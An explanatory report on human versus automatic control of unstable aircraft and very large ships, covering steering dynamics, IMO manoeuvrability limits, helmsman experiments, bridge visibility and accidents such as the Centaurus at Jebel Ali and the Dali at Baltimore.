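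People also miss failures of automation that usually works. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) asked 24 volunteers to steer, manage fuel and supervise an automatic engine monitor on a computer. The volunteers caught about four fifths of the monitor's failures when its reliability kept changing, but only about a third when it stayed constant. They were not pilots, and the failures were far more common than in an airliner, so the exact figures would not apply in a cockpit.

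One possible remedy for sudden handovers is to warn the pilot early. Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy (2020), in *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots*, measured how much of a control surface's movement the autopilot has left. If a surface can move 20 degrees and the autopilot is using 15, a quarter remains. In one arrangement, the pilot watches this reserve and takes over before it runs out. In another, the autopilot keeps flying while the pilot judges how serious the fault is and gives the autopilot two numbers to use.

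In simulations of damaged controls, these methods kept the aircraft closer to its intended path and left more control in reserve. The subjects were one airline pilot and several students, so this is an early result. The methods would not have helped on Air France 447, where the autopilot had lost its data rather than run out of control movement.

### What envelope protection prevents

Giving pilots more direct control has its own risks, because pilots also stall aircraft that do exactly what they command. In February 2009, the crew of a Colgan Air turboprop let their speed fall too low while approaching Buffalo, New York. The autopilot disconnected, the control column shook to warn of a stall, and the captain pulled back on it. The aircraft stalled and crashed, killing 50 people. Envelope protection like Airbus's would have limited the angle of attack however hard the captain pulled.

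A month earlier, an A320 had lost both engines to birds over New York. Its captain flew slowly and held the stick well back as he landed on the Hudson River, and the flight computers kept the aircraft from stalling. Everyone survived. The US investigators noted a small drawback in that the computers also held back some of the nose-up movement he asked for just before touchdown.

Air France 447 stalled in a mode without stall protection, so the crash is weak evidence against having it. The main weakness of the protection is that it depends on sensors that can fail. Qantas 72 shows how it can cause harm, but investigators knew of only one such event in 28 million flight hours. The stalls it prevents are harder to count, because a flight that does not crash is seldom investigated. The accident record of fly-by-wire airliners is imperfect evidence, but it suggests that the protection does much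 more good than harm.

### Handing back an unstable aircraft

More practice, clearer warnings and an off switch help only if the pilot can fly the aircraft without the automation. The table shows how much an uncorrected error would grow in the three seconds Boeing allowed for a pilot to respond.

| Aircraft | Doubling time (seconds) | Growth in three seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's planned supersonic airliner, at its design limit | 6 | 1.4 times |
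| T-33 that test pilots could land | 2 | 2.8 times |
| 1903 Wright Flyer | 0.41 | About 160 times |
| X-29 at its most unstable | 0.12 | About 33 million times |

The last figure has no physical meaning, because the X-29 would have tumbled or broken up long before reaching it. With that doubling time, an error of a thousandth of a degree grows past one degree in 1.2 seconds. In the slowest case, a pilot has time to take over.

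On an aircraft like the X-29, the automatic back-up mode must not depend on the data that have failed. The National Research Council's *Aviation Safety and Pilot Control* (1997) recommends such back-up modes for every signal that is critical to flight control. It also warns that switching modes can jolt the aircraft and start a pilot-induced oscillation, so the switch has to be smooth.

An X-31 was lost in January 1995 after its flight computers acted on a wrong airspeed reading. The X-31 was an unstable research aircraft whose computers used airspeed to decide how far to move the control surfaces. The surfaces have less effect at low speed, so the computers moved them farther. When ice blocked the airspeed probe, the reading fell and the corrections became too strong for the aircraft's true speed. The aircraft began to oscillate, then pitched up out of control, and the pilot ejected. The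 X-31 had a back-up mode that did not use the airspeed reading and would still have stabilised the aircraft, but nobody had selected it.

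## Why do very large ships respond so slowly, and can a person steer them?

A very large ship responds slowly because its rudder has to turn a quarter of a million tonnes. The ship travels several times its own length before completing a turn. A trained person can steer it in open water, even if it doesn't hold a straight course by itself, because deviations from course grow slowly. The hard part is judging a manoeuvre minutes ahead. In port, wind and shallow water can overpower the rudder, and the ship then needs tugs whether a person or a computer is steering.

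### How a rudder turns a ship

When the helmsman turns the rudder to starboard, the passing water pushes the stern to port. The whole ship slides slightly to port at first, and the hull comes to point to starboard of its direction of motion. The angle between the ship's heading and its direction of motion is the drift angle.

Much of the turning effect then comes from the hull. Because it moves at an angle, the water presses on its port side, hardest towards the bow, which turns the ship further to starboard. The water also resists the rotation, and the ship settles into a steady turn when the two effects balance. According to the *Explanatory Notes to the Standards for Ship Manoeuvrability* (2002) from the IMO, the United Nations shipping agency, the rudder's sideways force is often small compared with the other sideways forces on the hull. The rudder can still control the turn because it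 acts so far back.

### Nomoto's equation

*Nomoto Models*, a course text on ship motion, credits Nomoto and colleagues with a simple description of this process, published in 1957:

T · dr/dt + r = K · δ

Here r is the rate of turn and δ is the rudder angle. K is the steady rate of turn that each degree of rudder eventually produces. T is the time the rate of turn takes to reach 63 per cent of its final value after the rudder moves.

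T and K both depend on how long the ship takes to travel its own length. In *Tutorial 06*, an exercise from the same course, T is twice that time and K is one divided by that time. For the exercise's 150-metre ship at 12 knots, T is 49 seconds. For a 400-metre ship with the same proportions and speed, T is 130 seconds, and the same rudder angle turns the ship at three eighths of the smaller ship's rate.

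If the helmsman of the 400-metre ship puts the rudder over by 10 degrees, the heading changes by only half a degree in the first 30 seconds, less than two degrees in the first minute and about 6 degrees in the first two minutes. If the helmsman then centres the rudder, the ship turns another 12 degrees before it straightens out. To stop the turn sooner, the helmsman has to apply opposite rudder well before the ship reaches the intended heading.

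The equation is approximate. It leaves out the speed a ship loses in a hard turn, and Artyszuk found that it cannot reproduce arbitrary manoeuvres accurately, even with small rudder angles.

### Turning and stopping, measured in ship lengths

IMO's *Standards for ship manoeuvrability* apply to ships of 100 metres or more built since 2004, though the resolution only invites governments to encourage their use. Most of the limits are in ship lengths. With the rudder hard over, a ship must travel no more than 4.5 lengths ahead before its heading has changed by 90 degrees (the advance), and must have moved no more than 5 lengths sideways when its heading has changed by 180 degrees (the tactical diameter). With 10 degrees of rudder, the heading must change by 10 degrees within 2.5 lengths, which is one kilometre for a 400-metre ship.

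A zigzag test measures how well a ship stops turning. The helmsman applies 10 degrees of rudder, waits until the heading has changed by 10 degrees, and then applies 10 degrees the other way. The overshoot is how much farther the heading swings before the ship starts to turn back. A second version uses 20 degrees instead of 10.

The table compares the limits with trials that Eloot and colleagues collected for two ships, each about 400 metres long.

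| Measurement | IMO limit | Limit for 400 metres | COSCO Shipping Aries | MSC London |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advance | 4.5 lengths | 1.8 km | 0.9 km | 1.1 km |
| Tactical diameter | 5 lengths | 2 km | 1.1 km | 1.3 to 1.6 km |
| First overshoot, 10-degree zigzag | 20 degrees at these ships' speeds | – | 2.9 to 3.0 degrees | 3.2 degrees |
| First overshoot, 20-degree zigzag | 25 degrees | – | 7.4 to 8.3 degrees | 6.3 degrees |
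| Stopping distance from full speed | 15 lengths | 6 km | 4.1 km | 5.6 km |

Both ships are well inside the turning limits, as was the CMA CGM Vasco de Gama, which ran aground near Southampton. It overshot by only 3.0 degrees in the 10-degree zigzag test. Nomoto's equation with the values in the exercise predicts about 3.4 degrees, so those values are realistic for ships of this kind.

These results somewhat overstate how well the ships handle. The two ships in the table turned in ballast, meaning without cargo, but the limits apply to a fully loaded ship, which usually handles worse. The Aries also slowed its propeller during the turns, and wind or current seems to have affected its results.

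Longer ships therefore need more distance and time to turn, but not necessarily more ship lengths. If two ships have the same hull shape and the same proportion of rudder, their turning paths should also have the same shape, with size proportional to ship length. The limits scale in the same way, allowing an advance of 450 metres for a 100-metre ship and 1,800 metres for a 400-metre ship. The large ships in these trials are too similar in length to test this rule, but they easily meet limits that also apply to much smaller ships. Their larger turning paths are a problem because channels and harbour basins have not grown in proportion.

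Stopping depends more on the type of ship. IMO gives a formula for the stopping distance S in ship lengths, if the ship stays on a straight path:

S = A · ln(1 + B) + C

A is larger for a ship that is heavy relative to its water resistance, B is larger for one with little power astern, and C accounts for the distance travelled while the engine reverses. A is typically 5 to 8 for a cargo ship and 14 to 16 for a very large oil tanker. For a 300-metre tanker travelling at 15 knots with a steam turbine, A is 16, B is 1.5 and C is 0.8. The tanker therefore needs 15.5 ship lengths, or 4.6 kilometres, to stop, which is just over the normal limit. Governments may allow up to 20 lengths for very heavy ships.

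Human reaction time hardly matters here. If the officer on that tanker takes an extra second to order full astern, the ship travels only another 8 metres.

### Ships that will not hold a straight course

With its rudder amidships, a course-stable ship settles on a new straight course after a small disturbance, while a course-unstable ship starts to turn and keeps turning. A small turn grows if the water's push near the bow outweighs the water's resistance to the ship's rotation, the two effects described above.

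Engineers measure a ship's directional stability with a spiral test. The ship starts in a steady turn with about 15 degrees of rudder, say to starboard. The helmsman reduces the angle in steps, waiting each time until the rate of turn is constant. A stable ship stops turning when the rudder reaches its neutral position. An unstable ship keeps turning to starboard with the rudder amidships, and even with a little port rudder, until it abruptly swings to port. When the helmsman repeats the steps in the other direction, it swings back at a different rudder angle. A graph of the unstable ship's turning rate against rudder angle therefore contains a loop, called a hysteresis loop.

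*Theory and Observations on the Use of a Mathematical Model* (Norrbin, 1971) describes an unstable tanker about 310 metres long, with a carrying capacity of 230,000 tons deadweight. On a plot of turning rate against rudder angle, its loop was 0.5 degrees per second high and a little over 3 degrees wide. If the loop was symmetrical, the ship would have settled into a turn of about 0.25 degrees per second with the rudder amidships, completing a circle in about 24 minutes. At a steady 15 knots, that circle would be about 3.5 kilometres across.

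The tanker's divergence, unlike the X-29's, ends in a gentle turn that a few degrees of opposite rudder can reverse. In open water, the main risk is that nobody notices the turn.

Tankers are more prone to course instability than container ships because they have fuller hulls. A large tanker's underwater hull typically fills more than 80 per cent of a box with the same length, width and depth. The container ships MSC London and COSCO Shipping Aries each fill about 70 per cent, based on the dimensions that Eloot and colleagues give. The tanker therefore has more mass for the same side area. In a turn, that mass carries it farther outwards, which increases the drift angle and strengthens the push near the bow. A slender stern also steadies a ship somewhat, like an aircraft's fin, and a blunt stern does this less well.

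A ship's directional stability depends on the shape of its stern and how it is loaded, as well as on the fullness of its hull. IMO notes that a ship that floats deeper at the stern, as ships in ballast often do, is likely to be much more stable than one that floats level. Some instability has a benefit, because unstable ships tend to turn more tightly.

### Is the instability too fast for a person?

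IMO considers some instability fully acceptable, and allows more of it in long, slow ships because their helmsmen have more time. The limit depends on how long a ship takes to travel its own length. A 310-metre tanker at 15 knots takes 40 seconds, and is allowed a hysteresis loop about 10 degrees of rudder wide. A 100-metre ship at 20 knots takes under 10 seconds, and is allowed a loop only a fraction of a degree wide.

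A rough calculation supports this. If a turn grows by a factor of e, about 2.7, in the 40 seconds the tanker takes to travel its own length, the unstable pole is 0.025 radians per second and the doubling time is 28 seconds, about 200 times as long as the X-29's. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, the pole times the delay is less than 0.01, far below the simple bound of 1. If a helmsman took ten seconds to respond, the product would still be only 0.25.

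The bound leaves out a difficulty that matters more on a ship. The rudder changes the rate of turn first, then the heading, and then the ship's position. A helmsman who responds only to the present error will correct too late, however quickly they move the wheel. IMO reports that helmsmen anticipate the swing by about 10 to 20 degrees of phase. In a weave that repeats every four minutes, this means acting about 7 to 13 seconds early.

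### Experiments with people at the helm

In the late 1960s, a published analysis indicated that nobody could steer a ship beyond a certain size by hand. Worried shipbuilders asked a Swedish laboratory to test the claim on a simulator, starting in 1967. Norrbin, who worked there, reports that helmsmen adapted remarkably well, and that a display of the rate of turn made steering easier. Trials at sea confirmed the simulator results. Norrbin himself steered the unstable 230,000-ton tanker in a following sea raised by a force 6 wind.

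Helmsmen could keep the tanker on a straight heading with small rudder movements, as long as the rate of turn stayed within about 40 per cent of the loop's height. Norrbin warned against applying that figure to other ships.

He also tested smaller versions of the tanker. A scale model responds faster than the real ship, in proportion to the square root of the scale, so a 1:100 model responds ten times as fast. Two helmsmen steered simulations of the full-sized tanker and of four such models. Both lost control of the two smallest, so the ship was harder to steer when it was small and fast, the opposite of the claim that had started the research.

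The helmsmen's slow reactions alone probably do not explain the failure. With the growth rate assumed above, the turn of a 1:100 model would double in about 3 seconds, and people can balance things that tip over much faster. The helmsmen also had only a short time to practise on each model, and had to anticipate how the rudder would affect the heading.

Dutch researchers found that slowness itself makes a ship harder to handle. *De invloed van een ingekrompen tijdschaal op het leren manoeuvreren* (Truijens, Wagenaar and van Wijk, 1970) describes an earlier experiment by Wagenaar and Michon, in which marine pilots and people used to steering model ships steered a simulated giant tanker. The participants generally found the tanker easier to handle when the simulation ran five times as fast as real life.

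Truijens and colleagues then tested 12 ship's officers, only one of whom had served on a ship above 25,000 tons. The simulated tanker was 300 metres long, displaced 250,000 tons and was course-stable. It started 62.5 metres to one side of a line marked by two lights on shore. The officers had to reach the line quickly and stay on it for the rest of a 15-minute run at 8 knots, in a strong wind and a slight current.

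Preliminary tests had shown that the task was too hard for some people, so the experimenters added advice. They told the officers to plan the whole manoeuvre beforehand, because correcting errors as they appeared would not work. They also told the officers to apply opposite rudder long before the ship reached the line, because if they waited until it crossed, it would go far past.

Half the officers practised in real time and half at five times normal speed. Both groups improved, and the faster group did as well as the other in the real-time tests. But all the officers did far worse than the marine pilots and model-ship steerers in the earlier work. Their methods also varied widely. Over four test runs, one officer moved the rudder from one side to the other 17 times and another 115 times. Truijens and colleagues concluded that the officers had not mastered the concepts involved in handling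 a very large ship.

The two sets of experiments may be consistent. Speeding up a large ship shortens the delay between cause and effect and makes its movements easier to notice, until the ship becomes too quick to follow. However, Norrbin's helmsmen were keeping an unstable ship on a heading, while the Dutch officers were steering a stable one onto a line, so the results do not show which speed is easiest.

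Skilled helmsmen appear to cope with a large ship's slow response by predicting its motion. Veldhuyzen (1976), in the Delft doctoral thesis *Ship Manoeuvring Under Human Control*, modelled a helmsman who estimates the true heading from an unsteady compass, predicts where the ship is going from a simplified picture of how it behaves, and chooses a rudder angle from that prediction. The model described steering in both calm and disturbed water. In calm water, a simpler model based on the strength, lag and lead of the helmsman's response also worked. Veldhuyzen (1977), in *Modelling the human operator of slowly responding systems using linear models*, found that McRuer's crossover model also applies to helmsmen of large ships.

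*Human control of ships in narrow fairways* suggests that people steering ships combine a planned sequence of actions with corrections along the way. This would explain why experience matters so much, since a good plan depends on knowing how the ship will respond.

Automatic help can still make an unstable ship easier to steer. Koyama (1972) used a simulation and tests on a 200,000-ton tanker to study adding a subsidiary automatic control to manual steering, a marine form of stability augmentation. The control was meant to improve course-keeping on a ship that people could already steer.

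### Low speed

The force on a rudder grows roughly with the square of the water's speed past it, so a rudder in undisturbed water produces about 7 per cent as much force at 6 knots as at 22 knots. The propeller also drives water over the rudder, so the crew can increase the force with a short burst of engine power, called a kick.

On the largest ships, even a kick, a short burst of engine power that helps the rudder turn the ship, may need planning. Eloot and colleagues report that the COSCO Shipping Aries normally runs its propeller at up to 37 revolutions a minute in harbour, which gives about 12 knots. The engine room needs two minutes' notice to provide 47 revolutions a minute and five minutes' notice to provide 57.

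The UK Marine Accident Investigation Branch's *Report on the investigation of heavy contact with the quay* (2018) shows how slowly a turn can develop. On 4 May 2017 the CMA CGM Centaurus, a 364-metre container ship, began turning to port into a basin at Jebel Ali in the United Arab Emirates at 6.3 knots. About three minutes later, the ship was turning at only 12 degrees a minute, although the marine pilot wanted 20 to 25 and had ordered full rudder and full power from the engine, the bow thruster and two tugs.

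At 12 degrees a minute, a 90-degree turn takes seven and a half minutes. A ship moving at 6 knots covers 1.4 kilometres in that time, nearly four times the length of the Centaurus. The Centaurus also slid sideways to starboard as it turned, and hit the quay. MAIB found that it had been going too fast for the manoeuvre.

### Shallow water, squat and banks

The Centaurus floated 15.5 metres deep, and the port had dredged the basin to 16.5 metres. When a ship has so little water under it, water cannot easily pass beneath the hull as the ship moves sideways. Norrbin explains that this increases the resistance to turning and the mass of water the ship must move with it. The drift angle is smaller, and the ship may have trouble getting round a bend designed for ships with more water beneath them.

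IMO wants trials in water more than four times as deep as the ship's draught, the depth of hull below the waterline. For a draught of 16 metres, that means more than 64 metres of water. Good trial results therefore do not guarantee good handling in the shallower water of a port.

Shallow water usually makes a ship more course-stable and slower to turn. But Norrbin cites experiments by Fujino in which some ships stable in both deep and very shallow water lost their stability at depths in between. A helmsman could therefore find the ship handling differently as it approaches a port.

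A moving ship also sinks a little lower, an effect called squat. Water speeds up as it passes through the gap under the hull, which lowers its pressure. The Centaurus carried squat estimates for water 3.1 metres deeper than its draught, which were 7 centimetres at 4 knots and 18 centimetres at 6 knots. These estimates rise roughly with the square of the speed, which would give about 70 centimetres at 12 knots. Slowing down reduces squat but makes the rudder less effective.

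A similar effect draws a ship towards a nearby bank, because water flows faster through the gap on that side and the pressure there falls. At the same time, the bow swings away from the bank. Norrbin found that the attraction is roughly inversely proportional to the distance between the bank and the ship's centreline.

Turning the rudder towards a canal bank can move a ship away from that bank. Norrbin describes a 60,000-ton tanker approaching a left-hand bend in the Suez Canal, slightly left of the centreline. The marine pilot ordered left rudder, towards the nearer bank, for two minutes. This pushed the stern to the right, which moved the ship away from the bank and began the turn. In simulations of a canal, an autopilot that responded only to heading and rate of turn kept a tanker away from the banks. When the bow swung away from a bank, the autopilot steered back towards that bank until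 the ship was parallel to the canal, and the rudder force moved the ship back towards the middle.

### Wind on stacked containers

A loaded container ship presents a huge wall to the wind. The sideways force is roughly

F = ½ · ρ · C · A · V²

where ρ is the density of air, A is the side area above the water, V is the wind speed and C is a coefficient close to 1 for a wind from directly abeam. Eloot and colleagues give the MSC London a side area of 16,888 square metres. In a wind of 15 metres per second, about 29 knots, the force is

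½ × 1.225 × 1 × 16,888 × 15² ≈ 2.3 million newtons

or about 237 tonnes. The MSC London has two bow thrusters, propellers that push the bow sideways, with a combined power of 3,878 kilowatts. A common rule of thumb is about 15 kilograms of thrust per kilowatt, so together they push with about 58 tonnes. The two tugs that helped the Centaurus could pull with 62.6 and 65.1 tonnes.

| Wind or equipment | Sideways force (tonnes) |
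|---|---|
| Wind of 10 metres per second | 105 |
| Wind of 15 metres per second | 237 |
| Two bow thrusters | about 58 |
| Two tugs | 128 |
| Thrusters and tugs together | about 186 |

The thrusters and two tugs could hold the stationary ship against a wind of up to about 13 metres per second. At 15 metres per second, the ship would need at least one more tug of similar strength, and even then there would be almost no spare force for gusts. Thrusters also lose much of their effect when the ship is moving ahead. Removing the containers from the deck would roughly halve the side area and therefore the wind force.

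A ship under way can resist some crosswind by pointing slightly into it, but this takes up more of the channel. A ship 400 metres long and 59 metres wide, pointing 5 degrees off its track, occupies a strip about 93 metres wide. A computer might hold that angle more steadily than a helmsman, but the ship would still need the extra width. If the channel is too narrow, the port has to provide more tugs or wait for the wind to drop.

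## What do people fail to see or judge when handling very large ships?

People handling very large ships often cannot see the water near the hull, and they can misjudge the ship's speed and the right moment to begin a turn. A long ship in a port built for shorter ones leaves little room for such mistakes. But the accident record does not show that size alone makes a ship impossible for people to control. At Jebel Ali, a marine pilot began a turn at too high a speed and nobody stopped him. At Baltimore, the container ship Dali lost electrical power four minutes before it hit a bridge, and the crew could not restart the engine in time.

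### The view from the bridge

On a loaded container ship, the boxes on deck hide the sea just ahead. The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), the main treaty on ship safety, limits how far this hidden water may extend in front of the bow. The Nippon Foundation's *Navigation bridge visibility* gives the limit as two ship lengths or 500 metres, whichever is less, so it is 500 metres for any ship longer than 250 metres. The limit covers 10 degrees on either side of the bow and applies however deep the ship floats and whatever it carries on deck.

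Simple geometry gives the size of the blind zone. Suppose an officer's eyes are at height H above the water, the top of the tallest container stack is at height h, the stack is a distance d ahead of the officer, and the bow is a distance b ahead. The officer's line of sight over the stack meets the water at a distance H·d/(H − h), so the hidden stretch in front of the bow is

Z = H·d / (H − h) − b

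On a hypothetical ship, the navigator's eyes are 50 metres above the water and 250 metres behind the bow. A container stack 220 metres ahead of the navigator reaches 35 metres above the water. The blind zone is 483 metres long, just within the limit. Adding another layer of containers, 2.6 metres high, lengthens it to 637 metres. With the original stack, if the ship carries less weight and floats three metres higher, the blind zone is 527 metres, which also exceeds the limit.

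If the bridge is moved forward so that the bow is 140 metres ahead of the officer and the stack 110 metres ahead, the stack could be about six metres higher than in the first layout, enough for two more layers of containers. This is one reason the largest container ships have their bridge well forward of the engine room, with many of the containers behind it.

Masts, cranes and cargo also block narrow slices of the view to either side. SOLAS limits each blocked slice ahead of the ship's beam to 10 degrees, and their total to 20 degrees. A 10-degree slice hides a strip 175 metres wide at a distance of one kilometre, so an officer has to walk along the bridge now and then to check behind the obstruction.

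Some countries have granted exemptions that let ships carry cargo stacked almost to the level of the bridge windows. AMSA, the Australian maritime regulator, rejects these exemptions in its notice *Ensuring navigation bridge visibility* (2022) and warns that Australia may detain such a ship and make it unload the cargo.

At 12 knots, a ship covers 500 metres in 81 seconds. In that time, a 400-metre ship with 10 degrees of rudder turns by only a few degrees. The officer therefore has to notice a small boat before it disappears under the bow, because by then it is usually too late to steer round it. A smaller blind zone would do little to prevent collisions at that speed, but it would help in a harbour, where a ship moves slowly among tugs, buoys and quays.

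During close manoeuvres, the person directing the ship stands on a bridge wing, a platform that reaches to the ship's side. IMO's *Unified Interpretations of SOLAS Chapter V* accepts two ways of meeting the rule on the view from the wing. Either someone leaning out by up to 40 centimetres must be able to see straight down to the waterline at the ship's widest point, or someone on the wing must be able to see the sea along the ship's whole length, starting half a metre out from its side. But on a ship 60 metres wide, a person on one wing cannot see the water along the other side.

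Other people and equipment supply some of the information that a ship's handler lacks. The international collision rules require every ship to keep a proper lookout by sight, hearing and all other available means. In port, an officer at the bow can report distances by radio. A camera can show water that the containers hide, though distance is harder to judge from a flat picture than from a direct view.

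### Who gives the orders

On a ship entering port, the person who decides on a manoeuvre seldom touches the controls. A marine pilot usually gives the steering and engine orders and directs the tugs by radio. A helmsman turns the wheel, and an officer checks the ship's position. The master (the captain) remains responsible for the ship's safety and may overrule the marine pilot.

The marine pilot knows the port but may never have boarded that ship before, while the master who knows the ship may never have seen the berth. Under international guidance, the two should therefore agree on a plan before the ship enters confined water, and the crew should watch the marine pilot's actions throughout.

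Pilotage associations and senior marine pilots in Britain and north-west Europe told MAIB that crews of large container ships routinely gave pilots no plan for the approach. Many pilots were comfortable working without the crew's help and did not ask for it. They also had very little time after boarding to find out how competent the crew were.

Orders to tugs can also be miscommunicated. Marine Log's *Are box ships getting too big to berth safely at some terminals?* describes a Canadian investigation of an accident at Vancouver. To bring a container ship's bow towards the berth, the forward tug should have pushed and the aft tug pulled, but the tugs received the opposite orders and carried them out. The stern swung into the berth and hit a crane, whose boom fell on the ship. The tugs had enough power, and more skill at the helm would not have helped.

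### Where marine pilots lack technical help

In *Investigations on Container Ship Berthing from the Pilot's Perspective*, Gruenefeld, Stratmann and colleagues looked for the parts of berthing where equipment gives marine pilots too little support. They read accident reports, watched pilots at work on a ship, and surveyed 30 harbour pilots in Europe.

Gruenefeld and colleagues started with 1,492 accident reports from six national authorities, of which 223 involved container ships. Of those 223 accidents, 76 happened in harbours. They attributed 54 per cent of the harbour accidents to human error, 34 per cent to technical faults and 12 per cent to outside factors such as fog. These percentages are weak evidence about ship handling, because 34 of the 76 cases were injuries, such as falls from ladders, and only 29 were collisions and five were groundings.

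The researchers learned more from a visit to a ship, travelling from Bremerhaven to Hamburg on the Choapa Trader, a 294-metre container ship. As it berthed, the marine pilots kept moving around to see the tugs and the quay, and preferred to stand outside. They judged the ship's motion against fixed objects, especially the quay wall in the last stage. Containers often hid the tugs, so the marine pilots had to assume where the tugs were. They also often had to repeat parts of their orders because wind and background noise made them hard to understand.

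The master and three marine pilots said that berthing was by far the hardest part of the job. In the survey, harbour pilots said they talked with about six people at once, and that their largest manoeuvres used about four tugs. Twenty-five of the 30 had been in a dangerous situation because of a misunderstanding with a tug. One found a tug on the wrong side of the ship because he did not know the local commands, which differ between harbours. Even so, 23 said that communication with tugs had not changed in the past ten years.

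Gruenefeld and colleagues recommend a short-range radar, because ordinary radar does not show objects very close to a ship. They also suggest glasses that would mark the position of a hidden tug in the wearer's view. Marine pilots have no good way to check that a tug is doing what they asked, and a display of each tug's position and pull might help. The study did not test any of this equipment. The ship it studied was not one of the largest, so the problems it found are not limited to 400-metre ships, though taller stacks and more tugs probably make them worse on such ships.

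### How to judge a turn

A marine pilot planning a turn has to think about speed and rate of turn together. Instruments on the bridge show both. If a ship moves at speed v and turns at a steady rate ω, the radius of its path is

R = v / ω

with v in metres per minute and ω in radians per minute. At 6.3 knots a ship covers 194 metres a minute. If it turns at 25 degrees a minute, the radius is about 450 metres. If it manages only 12 degrees a minute, the radius is about 930 metres, and the ship needs a far larger basin.

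The rate of turn also builds up slowly, which makes a failing turn hard to recognise. On the CMA CGM Centaurus at Jebel Ali, the marine pilot wanted 20 to 25 degrees a minute, but the rate was only 12 after about three minutes. Nomoto's equation, with typical values for a ship of that length and speed, gives a rate after three minutes that is a little over half its final value. A reading of 12 could therefore have looked like a normal turn still developing. But in the shallow water of the port, the ship never reached the rate he wanted.

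### The turn at Jebel Ali

The Centaurus arrived on a clear day with a light wind and almost no tidal stream, and its engine and steering worked. The marine pilot had turned other deep ships into the basin, though none quite as large, and planned to start at 4.5 knots. He told a trainee that he would first see how the ship turned and would back it in if it was sluggish. Five minutes later, before the ship had changed course, he told the marine pilot of a departing ship that he would turn straight in.

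The departing ship then left its berth and waited for the Centaurus to clear the channel, which made it harder to change the plan. The marine pilot started the turn at 6.3 knots and was surprised to learn afterwards how fast the ship had been going.

MAIB repeated the turn in a simulator. The ship could not complete it from 6.3 knots, but could from 4 knots or less, even without tugs, with the bow thruster at full power. Even the planned speed of 4.5 knots was therefore slightly too high without help from tugs. Most bow thrusters lose power above 2 knots and do almost nothing above 5, so the extra speed widened the turn and left the thruster almost unable to tighten it.

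Less than a minute into the turn, the marine pilot said that turning too early would be a problem. The master replied, "I think it is too late." The pilot put the rudder hard over again and slightly increased the engine power, but he waited nearly two minutes before using more power, the thruster and the tugs.

The master did not take control. He had never been to that terminal and did not know what speed the marine pilot intended. The only turning data on board for a loaded ship in shallow water were based on a speed of 12.2 knots. The tugs were in position for a later stage of the berthing, and only the forward one had a line to the ship. If the other had been attached at the centre of the stern, it could have slowed the ship, helped it turn, or both.

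Eight minutes after starting the turn, the Centaurus hit the quay at 5.3 knots. The collision injured ten people ashore and knocked down a crane, which narrowly missed an occupied office building.

Bad judgement of speed caused the accident, and poor teamwork meant that nobody corrected the mistake. MAIB also criticised the pressure to work quickly. The port timed each arrival, had just cut its target for this terminal from 60 minutes to 55, and tied marine pilots' annual bonuses to such targets. The ship's size played a smaller part. Its length and weight left less room for error, and a starting speed based on experience with somewhat smaller ships was too high for this one.

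### Groundings in the Elbe and the Suez Canal

The CSCL Indian Ocean, a 400-metre container ship, was sailing up the Elbe to Hamburg on the evening of 3 February 2016 when its steering gear failed, according to Maritime Professional's *CSCL Indian Ocean Refloated*. WorldCargo News' *CSCL INDIAN OCEAN stranded in River Elbe* reported at the time that the ship had lost both steering and power. The Port of Hamburg's *Container vessel runs aground on the river Elbe* (2016) describes the marine pilots steering the ship to the side of the channel so that other ships could pass, which is hard to reconcile with a complete loss of both.

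The ship floated 11.5 metres deep, well within the Elbe's limits, and carried only about half the containers it could hold. The marine pilots seem to have judged the situation well, since traffic continued past the stranded ship. The ship's size made it very hard to move. Attempts with six and then seven tugs failed. Salvors had to pump out fuel and ballast and dredge around the hull, and they refloated it with 12 tugs on an unusually high tide, more than five days after it ran aground.

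On 23 March 2021, the 400-metre ship Ever Given swung across the Suez Canal in a strong wind and blowing sand, with two of the canal's marine pilots aboard. Its bow stuck in one bank and its stern in the other, blocking the canal completely for six days while hundreds of ships waited.

The cause of the Ever Given's grounding is harder to settle. The canal authority blamed the master, while the owner's lawyers blamed the authority for letting the ship enter in such weather. Wind on the stacked containers and suction from the banks probably both contributed. A more skilful crew might have kept the ship straight, but a lower wind limit or a tug escort might also have prevented the accident without better steering.

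The canal was blocked because of the ship's size. A ship shorter than the canal's width could have run aground without closing it. MAIB lists three other large container ships that had already grounded there between April 2015 and July 2016.

### The Dali at Baltimore

The Dali, which destroyed Baltimore's Francis Scott Key Bridge on 26 March 2024, was about 300 metres long, 100 metres shorter than the largest container ships. NTSB's *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2025), the final report of the US accident investigators, traces the disaster to one loose wire. Many people had taken the disaster as proof that container ships had grown too big.

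A label on the wire had kept the wire from going fully into its socket. At 1:25 a.m. the wire lost contact, a circuit breaker opened, and much of the ship lost power. The rudder's pumps and the main engine's cooling pump stopped, and the loss of cooling made the engine shut down automatically. The ship was moving at 8.9 knots, about 975 metres from the bridge.

The ship had been turning to starboard at less than one degree a minute, which a helmsman would normally correct without thinking. With the rudder centred and no power to move it, the rate of turn rose to 4.5 degrees a minute within about a minute. The NTSB explains that the ship was passing the mouth of another channel, where the shallow bank to port still pushed the bow away but the deeper water to starboard no longer pushed back.

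The crew restored power after 58 seconds, but it soon failed again. The pump they were using to supply fuel to the generators had not restarted by itself, because it was designed for cleaning the pipes. Nobody could restart the main engine in time. The marine pilots tried the rudder, an anchor and the bow thruster, and called for a tug that was 16 minutes away. The rudder was weak without water flowing from the propeller, and the ship was moving too fast for an anchor or thruster to help. The ship struck a pier of the bridge four minutes and nine seconds after the first blackout.

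The NTSB found that the marine pilots and crew acted promptly and communicated clearly. One of the pilots asked for the bridge to be closed, and police immediately stopped vehicles from driving onto it. The bridge was clear of traffic about 48 seconds before the impact, but nobody warned the road crew working on it, and six of them died.

The loss of machinery decided the outcome here. An automatic setting on the ship's circuit breakers would have cut the first blackout from 58 seconds to 10, although the engine would still have stopped. This supports more automation in the electrical system. Steering by computer would have made no difference, because a computer could not have moved the rudder without power either.

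Most bridge strikes have causes other than power, propulsion or steering failures. The NTSB examined Coast Guard records of 328 bridge strikes by ocean-going ships from 2002 to 2023. Fifteen cited a loss of power or propulsion and three cited steering faults, while 69 cited problems with manoeuvring, 23 cited current and 20 cited wind.

The size of modern ships mattered more to the bridge, which opened in 1977, when the largest container ships were about 210 metres long. Engineers estimate a bridge's yearly chance of collapse by multiplying five quantities:

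chance per year = N · P₁ · P₂ · P₃ · F

N is the number of ships that pass in a year. P₁ is the chance that a ship goes off course, P₂ the chance that it then hits a pier, and P₃ the chance that the pier collapses. F allows for barriers that protect the piers. The calculation covers each type and size of ship separately and adds up the results.

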